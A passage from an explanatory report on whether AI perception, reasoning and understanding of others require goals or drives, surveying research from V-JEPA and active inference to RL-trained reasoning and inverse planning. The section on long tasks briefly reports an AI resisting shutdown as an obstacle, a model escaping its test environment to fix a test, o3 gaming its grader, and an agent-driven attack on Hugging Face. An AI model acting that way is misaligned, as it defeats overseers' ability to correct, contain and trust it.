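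V-JEPA learned from videos without controlling the camera, and its training did not reward it for balls reappearing rather than vanishing. It had a training objective, but its predictions could not affect the videos, so it had no outcome to steer towards. This is good evidence that a system can learn to recognise some physical regularities without acting or wanting anything. But V-JEPA did benefit from human goals, because the people who filmed the videos chose where to point the camera.

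Researchers still disagree about how much such networks learn. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a related network tested in three simulated environments, where its prediction error, or "surprise", rose consistently when an object jumped to a random place. But *The Flip Test* (2026) argues that video models fail to learn the state of the world, and *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) questions the use of prediction error as a measure of physical understanding. A sudden jump is both physically impossible and visually unusual, and the error alone does not show which of these caused it. *LeWorldModel* therefore also includes tests in which an object abruptly changes colour but stays where it should be. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) examines where in the scene the surprise occurs.

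*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) raises the possibility that video alone will never be enough to learn how objects behave. If touch or movement is the missing ingredient, Held would be partly right about action. But a robot could collect that information without a goal, by pushing things at random, much as the agents of Richens and colleagues learned how their artificial world worked from records of random actions.

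### Choosing where to look

Human eyes see fine detail only near the centre of the gaze, so people constantly have to choose where to look. *Active inference*, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, uses closely related mathematics to describe how people make this choice and how they interpret what they see. This makes it possible to identify exactly where preferences enter the mathematics.

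For perception, the theory proposes that the brain minimises a quantity called free energy:

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\bigr] - \ln p(o)$$

Here *o* is an observation, *s* is its possible cause, and *q(s)* is the probability the perceiver assigns to each cause. The first term measures how far these probabilities are from those given by Bayes' rule. The second measures how unexpected the observation was. Suppose the hiker sees a dark patch on the path and, given her knowledge of paths and light, there is an 80% chance that it is a shadow and a 20% chance that it is a hole. Once she has seen the patch, the second term is fixed, so free energy is lowest when she assigns exactly those probabilities. The calculation does not include her wish to avoid falling into a hole.

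Preferences enter when she decides what to do next, because her choice affects what she will observe. The theory scores each plan *π* by its expected free energy, and the lowest score is best:

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\ln \tilde{p}(o)\bigr] - I_\pi(s;o)$$

The first term is low when the plan is likely to produce observations the agent prefers, which are those with a high *p̃*. *I* is the amount of information the agent expects to gain about the world.

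Suppose a hungry animal can stay in a dark room, where it will see no food, or look into a kitchen that has a 50% chance of containing food. Let *p̃* be 0.9 for seeing food and 0.1 for seeing none. The animal chooses the option with the lower score. Staying scores 2.30, while looking scores 1.20 for preference minus 0.69 for information, or 0.51, so the animal looks. If it had no preference about food, staying would score 0.69 and looking would score 0, so it would still look, but only to find out whether there was food. If its preference were reversed, staying would score 0.11 and looking would still score 0.51, so it would stay in the dark room.

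Critics of Friston's approach raised the *dark-room problem*. If animals act to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, where nothing would surprise them. The self-supervised network that gives every clip the same representation would be taking a similar shortcut. Friston and his colleagues replied that what surprises an animal depends on what kind of animal it is. One that expects to be fed and warm will be surprised by hunger in a dark room, although a cave-dwelling animal may be content there.

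The reply explains why animals leave dark rooms, but only by giving "expect" an unusual meaning. Under the theory, a starving animal expects food even if it correctly predicts that it won't find any today. Most people would say that it wants food. Desires therefore remain in active inference, expressed as probabilities that affect what the animal does rather than how it should interpret what it has already seen.

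Choosing where to look requires some way of ranking the options, unless the choice is fixed or random. The ranking doesn't have to come from a drive, since an installer could program a camera to look wherever it would gain the most information. Preferences can still affect what a perceiver learns. For example, a hiker who cares only about slippery stones may interpret every one of them correctly but never notice a heron nearby.

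### Seeing things as useful or dangerous

The psychologist James J. Gibson invented the word *affordance* for what the environment offers an animal, for good or ill. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on vision, he argues that people normally notice what they can do with an object before they notice its separate qualities. A surface that is level, flat, rigid and large enough affords support. If it is also knee-high, it affords sitting, though a child needs a lower seat than an adult. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch cube.

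Affordances are relative to a body, but Gibson denied that only a creature with needs could perceive them. The psychologist Kurt Koffka had claimed that a postbox invites someone to post a letter only when they have a letter to post. Gibson replied that the postbox always affords posting letters, and that people know this even when they have no letter to post. In his view, needs may affect whether a person attends to an affordance, but they don't create it. He warned against confusing the perception of an affordance with "the temporary special attraction it may have".

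So a machine could represent affordances without having needs, provided it had enough information about the body in question. For example, a program given a hiker's weight and stride length could work out which stones she could use. Gibson thought that children learn to perceive what things afford other people as well as themselves. To classify a stone as dangerous, a system also needs some standard of harm, but the harm may be to someone else. The program would not feel drawn to the safe stone or feel an urge to avoid the dangerous one. Those responses require something like a motive, but a system can detect the danger without them.

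Gibson thought that light usually contains enough information for animals to perceive affordances directly, though he recognised that animals make mistakes. In tests with a visual cliff, many crawling babies patted the glass over the drop but would not go out on it. Their caution may have been useful even though their perception was wrong.

### Useful perception and true perception

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that useful perceptions differ from the truth much more widely. He compares perception to the icons on a computer screen, which help people use files without resembling them. A simplified version of his evolutionary games illustrates his reasoning. Suppose waterholes contain one, two, three or four units of water, equally often. Those with two or three units are worth 10 points each. Those with one or four are worth nothing, because one unit is too little to drink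 and four bring floods. An animal that can see only two colours has to choose between two waterholes.

One animal sees one or two units as red and three or four as green. Its colours follow the true quantity, but each covers one good amount and one bad amount, so it averages 5 points however it chooses. A second animal sees two or three units as green and one or four as red. It can always pick a good waterhole unless both are bad, so it averages 7.5 points. In the long run, its descendants would replace those of the first.

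*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* proves a general theorem of this kind. It shows that a strategy that only maximises expected payoff does consistently better than one that estimates the true state of the world. The advantage grows with the number of possible perceptions.

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objected on the blog Leiter Reports (2019) that the winning animal does perceive the payoff accurately. He reads the games as comparing accurate perception of payoffs with accurate perception of resources, in a world designed to make the two differ. Hoffman replied in *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (Leiter Reports, 2019) that he and his co-authors had answered this objection in 2015.

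The example also gives the waterholes only one use. Suppose the animals must sometimes escape from predators by diving, and deeper water is always safer. The second animal's two colours now both mean an average depth of 2.5 units, so they don't help it choose, while the first animal can tell which waterhole is likely to be deeper. Perceiving true quantities is useful for many purposes, which fits the proof by Richens and colleagues that agents able to achieve a wide range of goals must have learned a model of the world.

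If Hoffman is right, evolving to serve an animal's goals may have made its perception less accurate, just as counting one kind of error double made the tumour classifier less accurate. His theorem gives no reason to think that a system needs goals to perceive accurately.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that different AI systems are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One way to measure convergence is to take a collection of captioned photographs and find the ten that a vision model represents most like a photograph of a stream, then find the ten captions that a language model represents most like that photograph's caption. If three of the captions belong to the ten photographs, the overlap is 0.3. The paper reports that the overlap is greater between larger vision and language models. The models had different training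 objectives, so this would be surprising if each objective produced its own way of representing the world.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers disagree about what the models are converging towards. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) takes a more limited view, which its subtitle calls Aristotelian. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this view limits convergence to local neighbourhoods, meaning which items are closest to each other. After a correction for chance, agreement on these neighbourhoods still grows with model size, while a broader measure of similarity mostly stops growing. Shi and colleagues show that the correction itself can produce this result, so they consider broader convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic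 Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that models come to share some large-scale structure, but much less when the test requires agreement on exact distances.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds that training makes language models' representations less alike, with average similarity falling from 0.864 in untrained models to 0.612 in trained ones. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data, and presents the result as a limit on Huh's hypothesis, not a refutation. Human goals could still influence the models through shared data, because people photograph and write about what interests them. Two models might represent streams similarly partly because the same kinds of people chose which streams to record.

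*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection, that correlations can't settle what a representation is about. A pattern inside a network that appears whenever the camera films a ball will also appear whenever the camera films a round patch of colour, so it could represent either. The paper suggests that a better account may have to consider what task a system uses its representations for. Perception would then involve some kind of purpose, but predicting the next frames may be enough. When a screen covers a ball, the patch of colour disappears but the ball is still there, and V-JEPA's prediction error is usually higher if the ball doesn't come out than if it does.

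## Reasoning and the choice of what to think about

The rules of logic don't depend on what anyone wants. To prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, a student can write the numbers as 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1. Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b* + 2, which is twice *a* + *b* + 1 and therefore even. Each step follows from the one before, whether the student enjoys mathematics or just wants to pass an exam. A proof-checking program can confirm every line without any information about her motives.

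But the rules of logic don't determine which step the student should take. She could just as validly multiply the two numbers, square their difference, or conclude that 2*a* + 1 is either odd or divisible by 7, though none of these steps would get her closer to a proof.

The number of possible chains of reasoning grows very quickly with their length. With ten possible steps at each of eight stages, there are 10⁸ chains, or 100 million. If only one reaches the answer, a reasoner who picks steps at random will succeed once in 100 million attempts on average. A guide that narrowed the ten steps to two at each stage would leave 2⁸ chains, or 256. Even if the guide kept the right step only 95% of the time, the whole correct chain would survive with a probability of 0.95⁸, about 66%.

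So something has to select the steps, and people who think that reasoning requires desires have a better argument here than they do about validity. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that bodily feelings help people discard bad options, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that brains keep or drop a thought according to how good it seems. Both ideas are about brains, and a machine might select its steps in some other way.

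### The value of a computation

Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out what a perfect selector would do. They treated each piece of thinking as an action with a benefit and a cost. Thinking is beneficial if it leads to a better decision than the system would otherwise have made, and it costs time. In a simplified form, the value of a computation *c* is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat{U}_c(a)\right] - \max_a \hat{U}(a) - \mathrm{cost}(c)$$

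Here *a* is a possible decision, *Û* is the system's current estimate of how good that decision is, and *Û_c* is its estimate after the computation. 𝔼 is the average over the computation's possible results.

Suppose a chess engine estimates that one move wins 60% of the time and a second move wins 50%. Examining the second move more deeply has a one-in-four chance of raising its estimate to 80%, and otherwise lowers it to 40%. The engine would switch to the second move if its estimate rose and keep the first if it fell, so it would win 65% of the time on average. The computation therefore adds five percentage points, minus whatever the engine loses by using time on the clock. Now suppose a third move wins 10% of the time, and no analysis could raise that above 30%. Examining it would give the engine more information about chess but could not change its decision, so the computation would have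 negative value because it uses up time.

The engine prefers winning, but the formula also works for a system that only has a question to answer. Someone asks whether a mathematical conjecture is true, and the system counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It initially gives the conjecture a 50% chance of being true. It could test a special case, which always holds if the conjecture is true and has a 60% chance of failing if the conjecture is false. There is a 30% chance that the case fails, and then the system can answer "no" with certainty. Otherwise the probability that the conjecture is true rises to 71%, and the system answers "yes". The test raises the system's chance of being right from 50% to 80%, so it is worth 0.30, minus a deduction for the computation it takes.

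That calculation doesn't favour "yes" over "no". The system needs to rank right answers above wrong ones, just as the even-handed theorem prover ranked an answer above no answer. But the person who asked the question can supply that ranking, and the system no longer needs it after answering. Choosing the steps towards an answer therefore requires a supplied goal but doesn't require a drive.

A question alone doesn't determine how long a system should think about it or what the system should think about next. Someone has to decide how much time the question is worth, and users can do this by setting a limit. A system that had to find its own questions would need some lasting way to rank them. This is the strongest argument that such a system needs a drive such as curiosity, although a list of open problems written by someone else could serve the same purpose.

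The exact value of a computation usually takes too long to calculate, because calculating it is itself a computation. Russell and Wefald used shortcuts, such as treating each computation as if it were the last one before the decision. This can go wrong when two special cases would change the answer only if taken together, because testing either one alone then looks worthless. Practical reasoners therefore need quick habits for choosing what to think about, and language models get these habits from training.

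### What reinforcement learning adds

A *base model*, which has had pretraining but no later training, selects steps by how probable they are as text. If mathematicians usually factor a certain kind of equation, the model gives factoring a high probability as the next step. The writers chose their steps because they wanted solutions, and the model learns from what they wrote, much as Lampinen and colleagues' network learned to experiment by imitating an expert. But people also write down wrong turns and bad arguments, so the most probable next step may not be the most useful one.

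In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on worked solutions. Apart from a layout requirement, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The model became much better at contest mathematics. Its solutions also grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach, although DeepSeek did not specifically reward these features.

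Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether pursuing reward teaches models to reason by giving them many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For example, a base model might have a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, while its RL-trained version has a 90% chance on the first and no chance on the second. With one attempt at each, the trained model would average 45% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts at each, the trained model would still solve only the first problem, while the base model would have a 99% chance of solving each.

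Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics when they compared base and RL-trained versions of four models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six sets of problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On a set called Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In one training run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

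Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 such problems from a school mathematics set, at least one solution was correct throughout. Tests on programming, where guessing hardly ever works, showed the same pattern.

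The base models had therefore learned from prediction how to take the steps, and reinforcement learning mostly made them take the right ones more often. But pass@256 counts a problem as solved if any of the 256 attempts is right, and the grader, not the model, picks out that attempt. A usable reasoner also needs some way to find its good reasoning among the bad, which this measure doesn't test.

Yue and colleagues also tested *distillation*, training a small model on solutions written by a stronger one. The small model solved more problems than its base version, no matter how many attempts both were given. It had learned new patterns of reasoning by imitating text, although the stronger model had learned partly from rewards.

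### Selecting steps without a reward

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether a base model could select good reasoning by itself. They gave it no further training and no information about which answers were right. Instead, they changed how a program draws text from it. If *p*(*x*) is the probability the model gives a complete solution *x*, their method aims to draw solutions with a probability proportional to

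$$p(x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 4$$

which makes probable solutions much more common and improbable ones much rarer.

Suppose a solution can begin by factoring an equation or by expanding it. Factoring leads to one solution with a probability of 0.40, and expanding leads to three solutions with a probability of 0.20 each. A program that compared only the first steps would favour expanding, which has a total probability of 0.60. The method instead raises the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power. This gives 0.0256 for factoring and 0.0048 for the three others combined, so the method factors 84% of the time. It favours a first step that leads to one likely solution over a first step that leads to several less likely ones.

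Nobody can list every possible solution, so the program approximates this. It writes a block of text, picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything after it, and tends to keep the new version if the model finds it more probable. It makes ten such attempts per block, which in these tests meant generating almost nine times as much text as usual. These are the results for one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

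| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Sharpening each word separately | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpening whole solutions | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The method came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, for which the RL-trained model had no special training. It ranks solutions by how probable they are, not by whether they solve the problem. This works because correct reasoning tends to be more probable than any particular mistake. Where a mistake is more probable than the correct reasoning, the method would make that mistake more likely.

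Later experiments suggest that whole-solution sharpening works less well on hard problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base with 120 AIME problems and found no consistent gain over ordinary methods. On the 2024 contest, the model scored 9.6% with the method, 10.0% without it and 23.1% after reinforcement learning. The method did help on MATH-500, but for three models it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Part of the disagreement with Karan and Du comes from the baseline. Zhang and colleagues' baseline already sharpened each word somewhat, and sharpening each word separately accounted for 19 of the 25 points gained in Karan and Du's mathematics results.

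Zhang and colleagues then asked where in a solution reinforcement learning makes its difference. They ran the base model and its RL-trained version side by side. Wherever the two models' favourite next words differed, the program used the trained model's word, and everywhere else the base model wrote the text. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the words or word-fragments:

| Method | Correct on the first attempt, 120 AIME problems |
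|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model with about 4% of its words from the trained model | 18.4% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% |
| Base model made to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of place | 4.5% |

The mixture recovered about 90% of the gain. In one solution, the base model had just added two numbers to get 809 and was about to start a new heading. The trained model supplied "Wait" instead, and the mixture then checked whether it had counted anything twice. The word alone doesn't help, since inserting it by rule made the results worse. Most of the borrowed words only changed the phrasing. In the solutions that Zhang and colleagues examined, pause words and the opening "Alright" together made up only about 2% of the borrowed words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model better at recognizing when its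 reasoning has gone wrong.

Because each borrowed word affects everything after it, the 4% redirected whole solutions and nearly doubled their length. The result still fits the distinction between taking a step and choosing one, because the base model could already check for double counting but seldom started to do so at the right moment. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, similarly found that whole-solution sharpening changes a base model's choices mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain. Sampling programs can use this to save time. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a different method that is 7 to 40 times faster than Karan and Du's, with comparable accuracy.

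These experiments don't isolate the effect of learning from prediction alone. Alibaba's developers used earlier Qwen models specialised in mathematics and programming to write some of Qwen3's pretraining text, so rewards may have shaped the text the base model was trained on. The experiments do show that a system can learn useful habits of selection from text, even if its own training never rewarded it for a right answer.

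### When reinforcement learning teaches something new

Other researchers have found cases where reinforcement learning did more than bring out what a base model could already do. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used a family of puzzles from Manufactoria, a game in which players build simple machines. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of them, even with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete success would have taught it very little, because nearly every attempt would have scored 0 and left the weights unchanged. The researchers instead trained it in stages on 742 puzzles, and it then solved all of another 100. The paper also cites ProRL, an experiment in which a model given unusually long reinforcement learning improved on letter puzzles that its base version did badly on.

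*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) explains why the findings differ. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve within 128 attempts only when pretraining had not already covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of the model's competence. Yue and colleagues mostly used standard mathematics and programming problems, which pretraining covers well, so they were less likely to see new abilities appear.

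A training objective that rewards success can therefore help a system learn reasoning that it could not easily learn by prediction. Once trained, the model can still use that reasoning to solve the puzzles without rewards. It might have learned a goal during training, as o3 seems to have done, but we can't tell from its puzzle scores.

### Tools and agents

So far, people have chosen the training data and decided how long the models could think. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a system that makes such choices for itself will be more intelligent than one that doesn't. He is answering Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed building powerful AI to work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves it to the user whether to follow it. Karnofsky called this kind of system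 a tool, as opposed to an agent, which carries out the best-scoring action itself.

Gwern's argument is partly economic. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the software can't make the system more than twice as fast, so its owners will want to remove the supervisor. His argument about intelligence is more relevant here. Some data are more informative than others, and some problems deserve more calculation, so a system learns more if it can choose its data and how much calculation to do on each problem.

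Suppose an experimenter wants to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, to within one degree. Testing at random temperatures would typically take a hundred or more samples. If she tests at 50 degrees, then at 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keeps halving the remaining range, seven samples are enough. Gwern gives many similar examples, including networks that adjust how long they work on a problem and programs that select which images to learn from.

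Choosing is even more useful when success takes a long sequence of actions. A robot that moves its arm at random will almost never grip a cup, and if it succeeds by luck, it is unlikely to repeat the movement. It will improve if it can instead try variations on its best attempt so far. The success of Richens and colleagues' agents, which learned from random actions, therefore doesn't show that random actions are enough for long tasks. If opening a door required the right one of ten movements at each of eight stages, random movements would open it about once in 100 million attempts. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, which reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

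He adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. Even then, the proof shows only that agents never have to be worse, not how much better they would be or whether a tool could do well enough.

Gwern's examples show that selecting what to compute makes a system more capable. But many of the choices he counts as "actions" involve no preference about the outside world. One is *attention*, the mechanism a network uses to weight some parts of its input more than others. Every modern language model uses it, including base models trained only to predict text. The halving procedure for the melting point is a fixed rule that a few lines of code could implement. In both cases, as with the Scientist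 AI's searches, somebody has supplied a standard such as accuracy, and the system needs no goal beyond meeting it.

AlphaGo and the robot arm are stronger evidence for goals, because they learned by trying to win or to grip. They suggest that goals are very useful for learning skills that have no recorded examples. But such a goal can be limited to the task, as it was for AlphaGo, which learned to win at Go without acquiring a wish to find opponents.

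### Long tasks and wanting

Some tasks are so long that nobody can supply every choice in advance. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a 2023 post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that succeeding at such tasks and having wants are more or less the same fact. A large engineering project will meet unforeseen obstacles, and it would never be finished if each one sent the system towards a different target. A system that succeeds must therefore keep returning to the same target, which is what Soares means by wanting something "in the behaviorist sense". He makes no claim about what happens inside the system or whether it feels anything. In his example, a blender doesn't want to blend apples, but people might say it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

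A simple calculation shows why recovering from errors is important. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the whole task, it will complete 100 steps about 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it will complete 1,000 steps about 37% of the time.

Like Turner, Soares thinks that a system may end up with a target other than the one its training rewarded. He warns that a system skilled at overcoming obstacles might treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky write that AI systems tend to become "more driven" as developers train them to be more effective (*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). They mention an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test.

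Turner replied that he saw no reason to accept Soares's reasoning as it stood and asked for predictions that could test it. He himself predicted that AI could do long tasks without having general goals that persisted across situations. He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, he was 85% confident that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. He expected most of the agency in such systems to come from the surrounding software, which would prompt a model to plan, criticise and revise. Another commenter objected that nobody knew how to measure whether a system was "tool-like", which makes it hard to settle the argument by testing the prediction.

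The two views conflict less than they seem to. Soares is talking about a system that pursues something while it works on a task, and Turner about goals that last across tasks. In this report's terms, Soares's argument supports a supplied or learned goal for long tasks in a changing world, and Turner denies that such tasks require a drive. Soares's argument is also close to a definition, and he calls his own point almost tautological. If a system overcame every obstacle to a result, it would be hard to deny that it was directing itself towards that result.

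*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some indirect evidence. It introduces simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability, and compares models' scores on them with their results on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. Scores on one adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench results, where the maximum is 1. Soares would expect this, but more capable models tend to do better on most tests, so general ability might explain both scores.

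AI systems now do much longer tasks than they did when Soares and Turner disagreed. Besides the translation of a 500,000-line program, Genewein and colleagues cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that a system produced in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. A translation of that size must involve many failed attempts, and whatever carried it out had to keep returning to the same target. These results fit Soares's first claim.

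They don't show which part of the system holds the target. An ordinary program could run a set of tests on the translated code, give a language model the first test that failed, request a correction, and repeat until every test passed. The model would answer one question at a time and might keep no memory of the others. If the tests were for a different program, the same model would work towards that program instead. The whole system would want something in Soares's sense, but the wanting would be in the loop that runs the tests, much as Turner predicted.

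Developers can also train a model on long tasks from beginning to end, and the habit of returning to a target may then become part of the model. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that such persistence can serve a target that no operator chose. But another agent had supplied that target, so the attack is not evidence of a drive. The results for o3 come closer to such evidence, since its sensitivity to the grader came from training and not from the request, but those tests used short coding tasks. To find out whether systems trained on long tasks have drives, researchers would have to examine what they do when nobody has given them a task, or after someone cancels one halfway through.

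## Theory of mind: modelling desires without having them

Researchers who want to know whether an AI system has a drive must infer it from what the system does. People routinely make the same kind of inference about each other. If a woman walking down a street turns round and starts running the other way, an onlooker may suppose that she has forgotten something or is late for an appointment. Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict behaviour from them.

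An observer does not need desires of its own to understand someone else's. If it sees a woman running because she is late, it might predict where she will go, work out what she wants, or respond in a way that suits her aims. Knowing how it feels to be late is different, because that depends on sentience rather than on having goals.

### Inferring a goal from a few steps

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes how an observer could infer a goal by running a planner backwards. A planner works out which actions would achieve a given goal, whereas *inverse planning* starts with the actions and works out which goal would have made them sensible. Vision reverses computer graphics in a similar way, by recovering a scene from an image instead of calculating an image from a scene.

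Suppose a walker is equally likely to want coffee or tea, and the café and the tea shop lie in different directions. If she wants coffee, there is a probability of 0.8 that her next step takes her towards the café. If she wants tea, the probability is 0.3. She steps towards the café, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{coffee} \mid \text{step}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.73$$

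A second step in the same direction raises the probability to 0.88.

Figures like 0.8 and 0.3 come from a model of how people plan. In the model, every move has a cost until the walker reaches her goal, and she usually but not always takes the cheaper route:

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_g(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta C_g(a')}}$$

Here *a* is a step, *g* is her goal, and *C* is the total cost of reaching the goal if she begins with that step. The number *β* measures how reliably she picks the option with the lower cost. Suppose she wants coffee, and the total cost is two units lower if she steps towards the café than if she takes the alternative step. If *β* is 0.69, she steps towards the café with probability 0.8. If *β* were zero, she would choose her steps at random, and an observer could infer nothing from them about what she wanted.

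The observer also needs assumptions about goals, such as whether they can change. Suppose the walker's third step takes her back towards the tea shop. An observer who assumes her goal is fixed still gives coffee a 67% chance. One who allows a 20% chance that she changed her mind just before that step gives coffee only 43%. Baker and colleagues compared several such assumptions in three experiments where people watched animated figures move through simple mazes. People judged a figure's goal as it moved, judged its earlier goal in retrospect, or predicted where it would go next. The results supported the view that people infer goals in this approximately rational way, at least for these simple scenes.

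The calculation has a variable for the walker's goal but none for the observer's. A café owner hoping for a customer would get the same probability, 0.73, as a passer-by who didn't care. The observer must rank the walker's routes by how well they serve her goal, but only to calculate this probability, just as a network might search for good chess moves only to predict a master's moves.

### Using one's own mind as a model

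Baker and colleagues suggest that people could interpret others with the same kind of mental machinery they use to plan their own actions. This is close to *simulation theory*, which the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced in its modern form in 1986 and Alvin Goldman later developed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates it with a chess player who wants to know what her opponent will do. She imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, uses her own decision-making to choose a move, and attributes that decision to the opponent. The rival view, *theory-theory*, is that people understand each other through a body of knowledge about how minds work, much of it unconscious.

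Simulation theory is the best reason to think that understanding desires requires having them. If people understand a thirsty friend by using their own motives, a machine without motives can't understand the friend that way. But a simulator feeds pretend goals into her decision-making. A chess player can predict her opponent's move by pretending to want the opponent to win, without wanting to lose herself. She needs a mechanism that can turn a goal into a decision. A chess engine has one, and works out its opponent's replies by running the same search with the scores reversed.

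A defender could reply that a mechanism only simulates if it also has another use. The philosopher Susan Hurley defined simulation as the *reuse* of a mechanism, such as using the visual system to imagine a banana instead of to see one. On this definition, a system that never made decisions of its own could not simulate anyone else's, but it might still understand them. The encyclopedia gives the example of Rosanna, an imaginary super-reasoner who produces an image of a banana from her detailed knowledge of how vision works, without using her visual system. Her image isn't a simulation under Hurley's definition, but it could be just as accurate. Similarly, a machine without desires could model them accurately from detailed knowledge of how they work.

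Someone who simulates other people with her own mind doesn't need to store general information about what makes people act. This advantage matters less for a language model, which has already learned a great deal from what people write about their motives. Even people can't rely on simulation alone. A coffee drinker who simulates a tea drinker without adjusting for the difference will predict that she'll go to the café for coffee. To get this right, the coffee drinker has to learn from some other source that the other woman prefers tea, and then represent a preference she doesn't have herself.

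### What behaviour leaves open

The walker's steps support the conclusion that she wants coffee only if the observer assumes that she is fairly good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't justify such an assumption. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns her wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *π*, and many pairs produce exactly the same behaviour:

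| What the walker wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | She picks steps that serve her wants | Walks to the café |
| To avoid coffee | She picks steps that serve her wants worst | Walks to the café |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine | Walks to the café |
| To take exactly the steps she takes | She does whatever she wants most at that moment | Walks to the café |

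Armstrong and Mindermann's proof relies on the fact that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Watching a person in more situations doesn't help identify her reward function, because the proof assumes that the observer can already predict everything she will do.

Occam's razor doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged:

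$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length, so "she wants coffee and is sensible" is hardly simpler than "she hates coffee and is perverse". The fixed routine may be the simplest, because it leaves out her wants. A realistic account would need to include the size of each bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

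This result implies that a machine without desires could predict people perfectly without determining what they want. But a machine that had to help someone would need to know what that person wants, because mistaking her reward function for its opposite could be disastrous.

People routinely agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. An observer's own desires could be one source of these assumptions. The length of a program depends on its language, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that some specially chosen language would make the realistic account the shortest. A human brain might work rather like such a language for describing other humans, because it already contains similar wants and biases.

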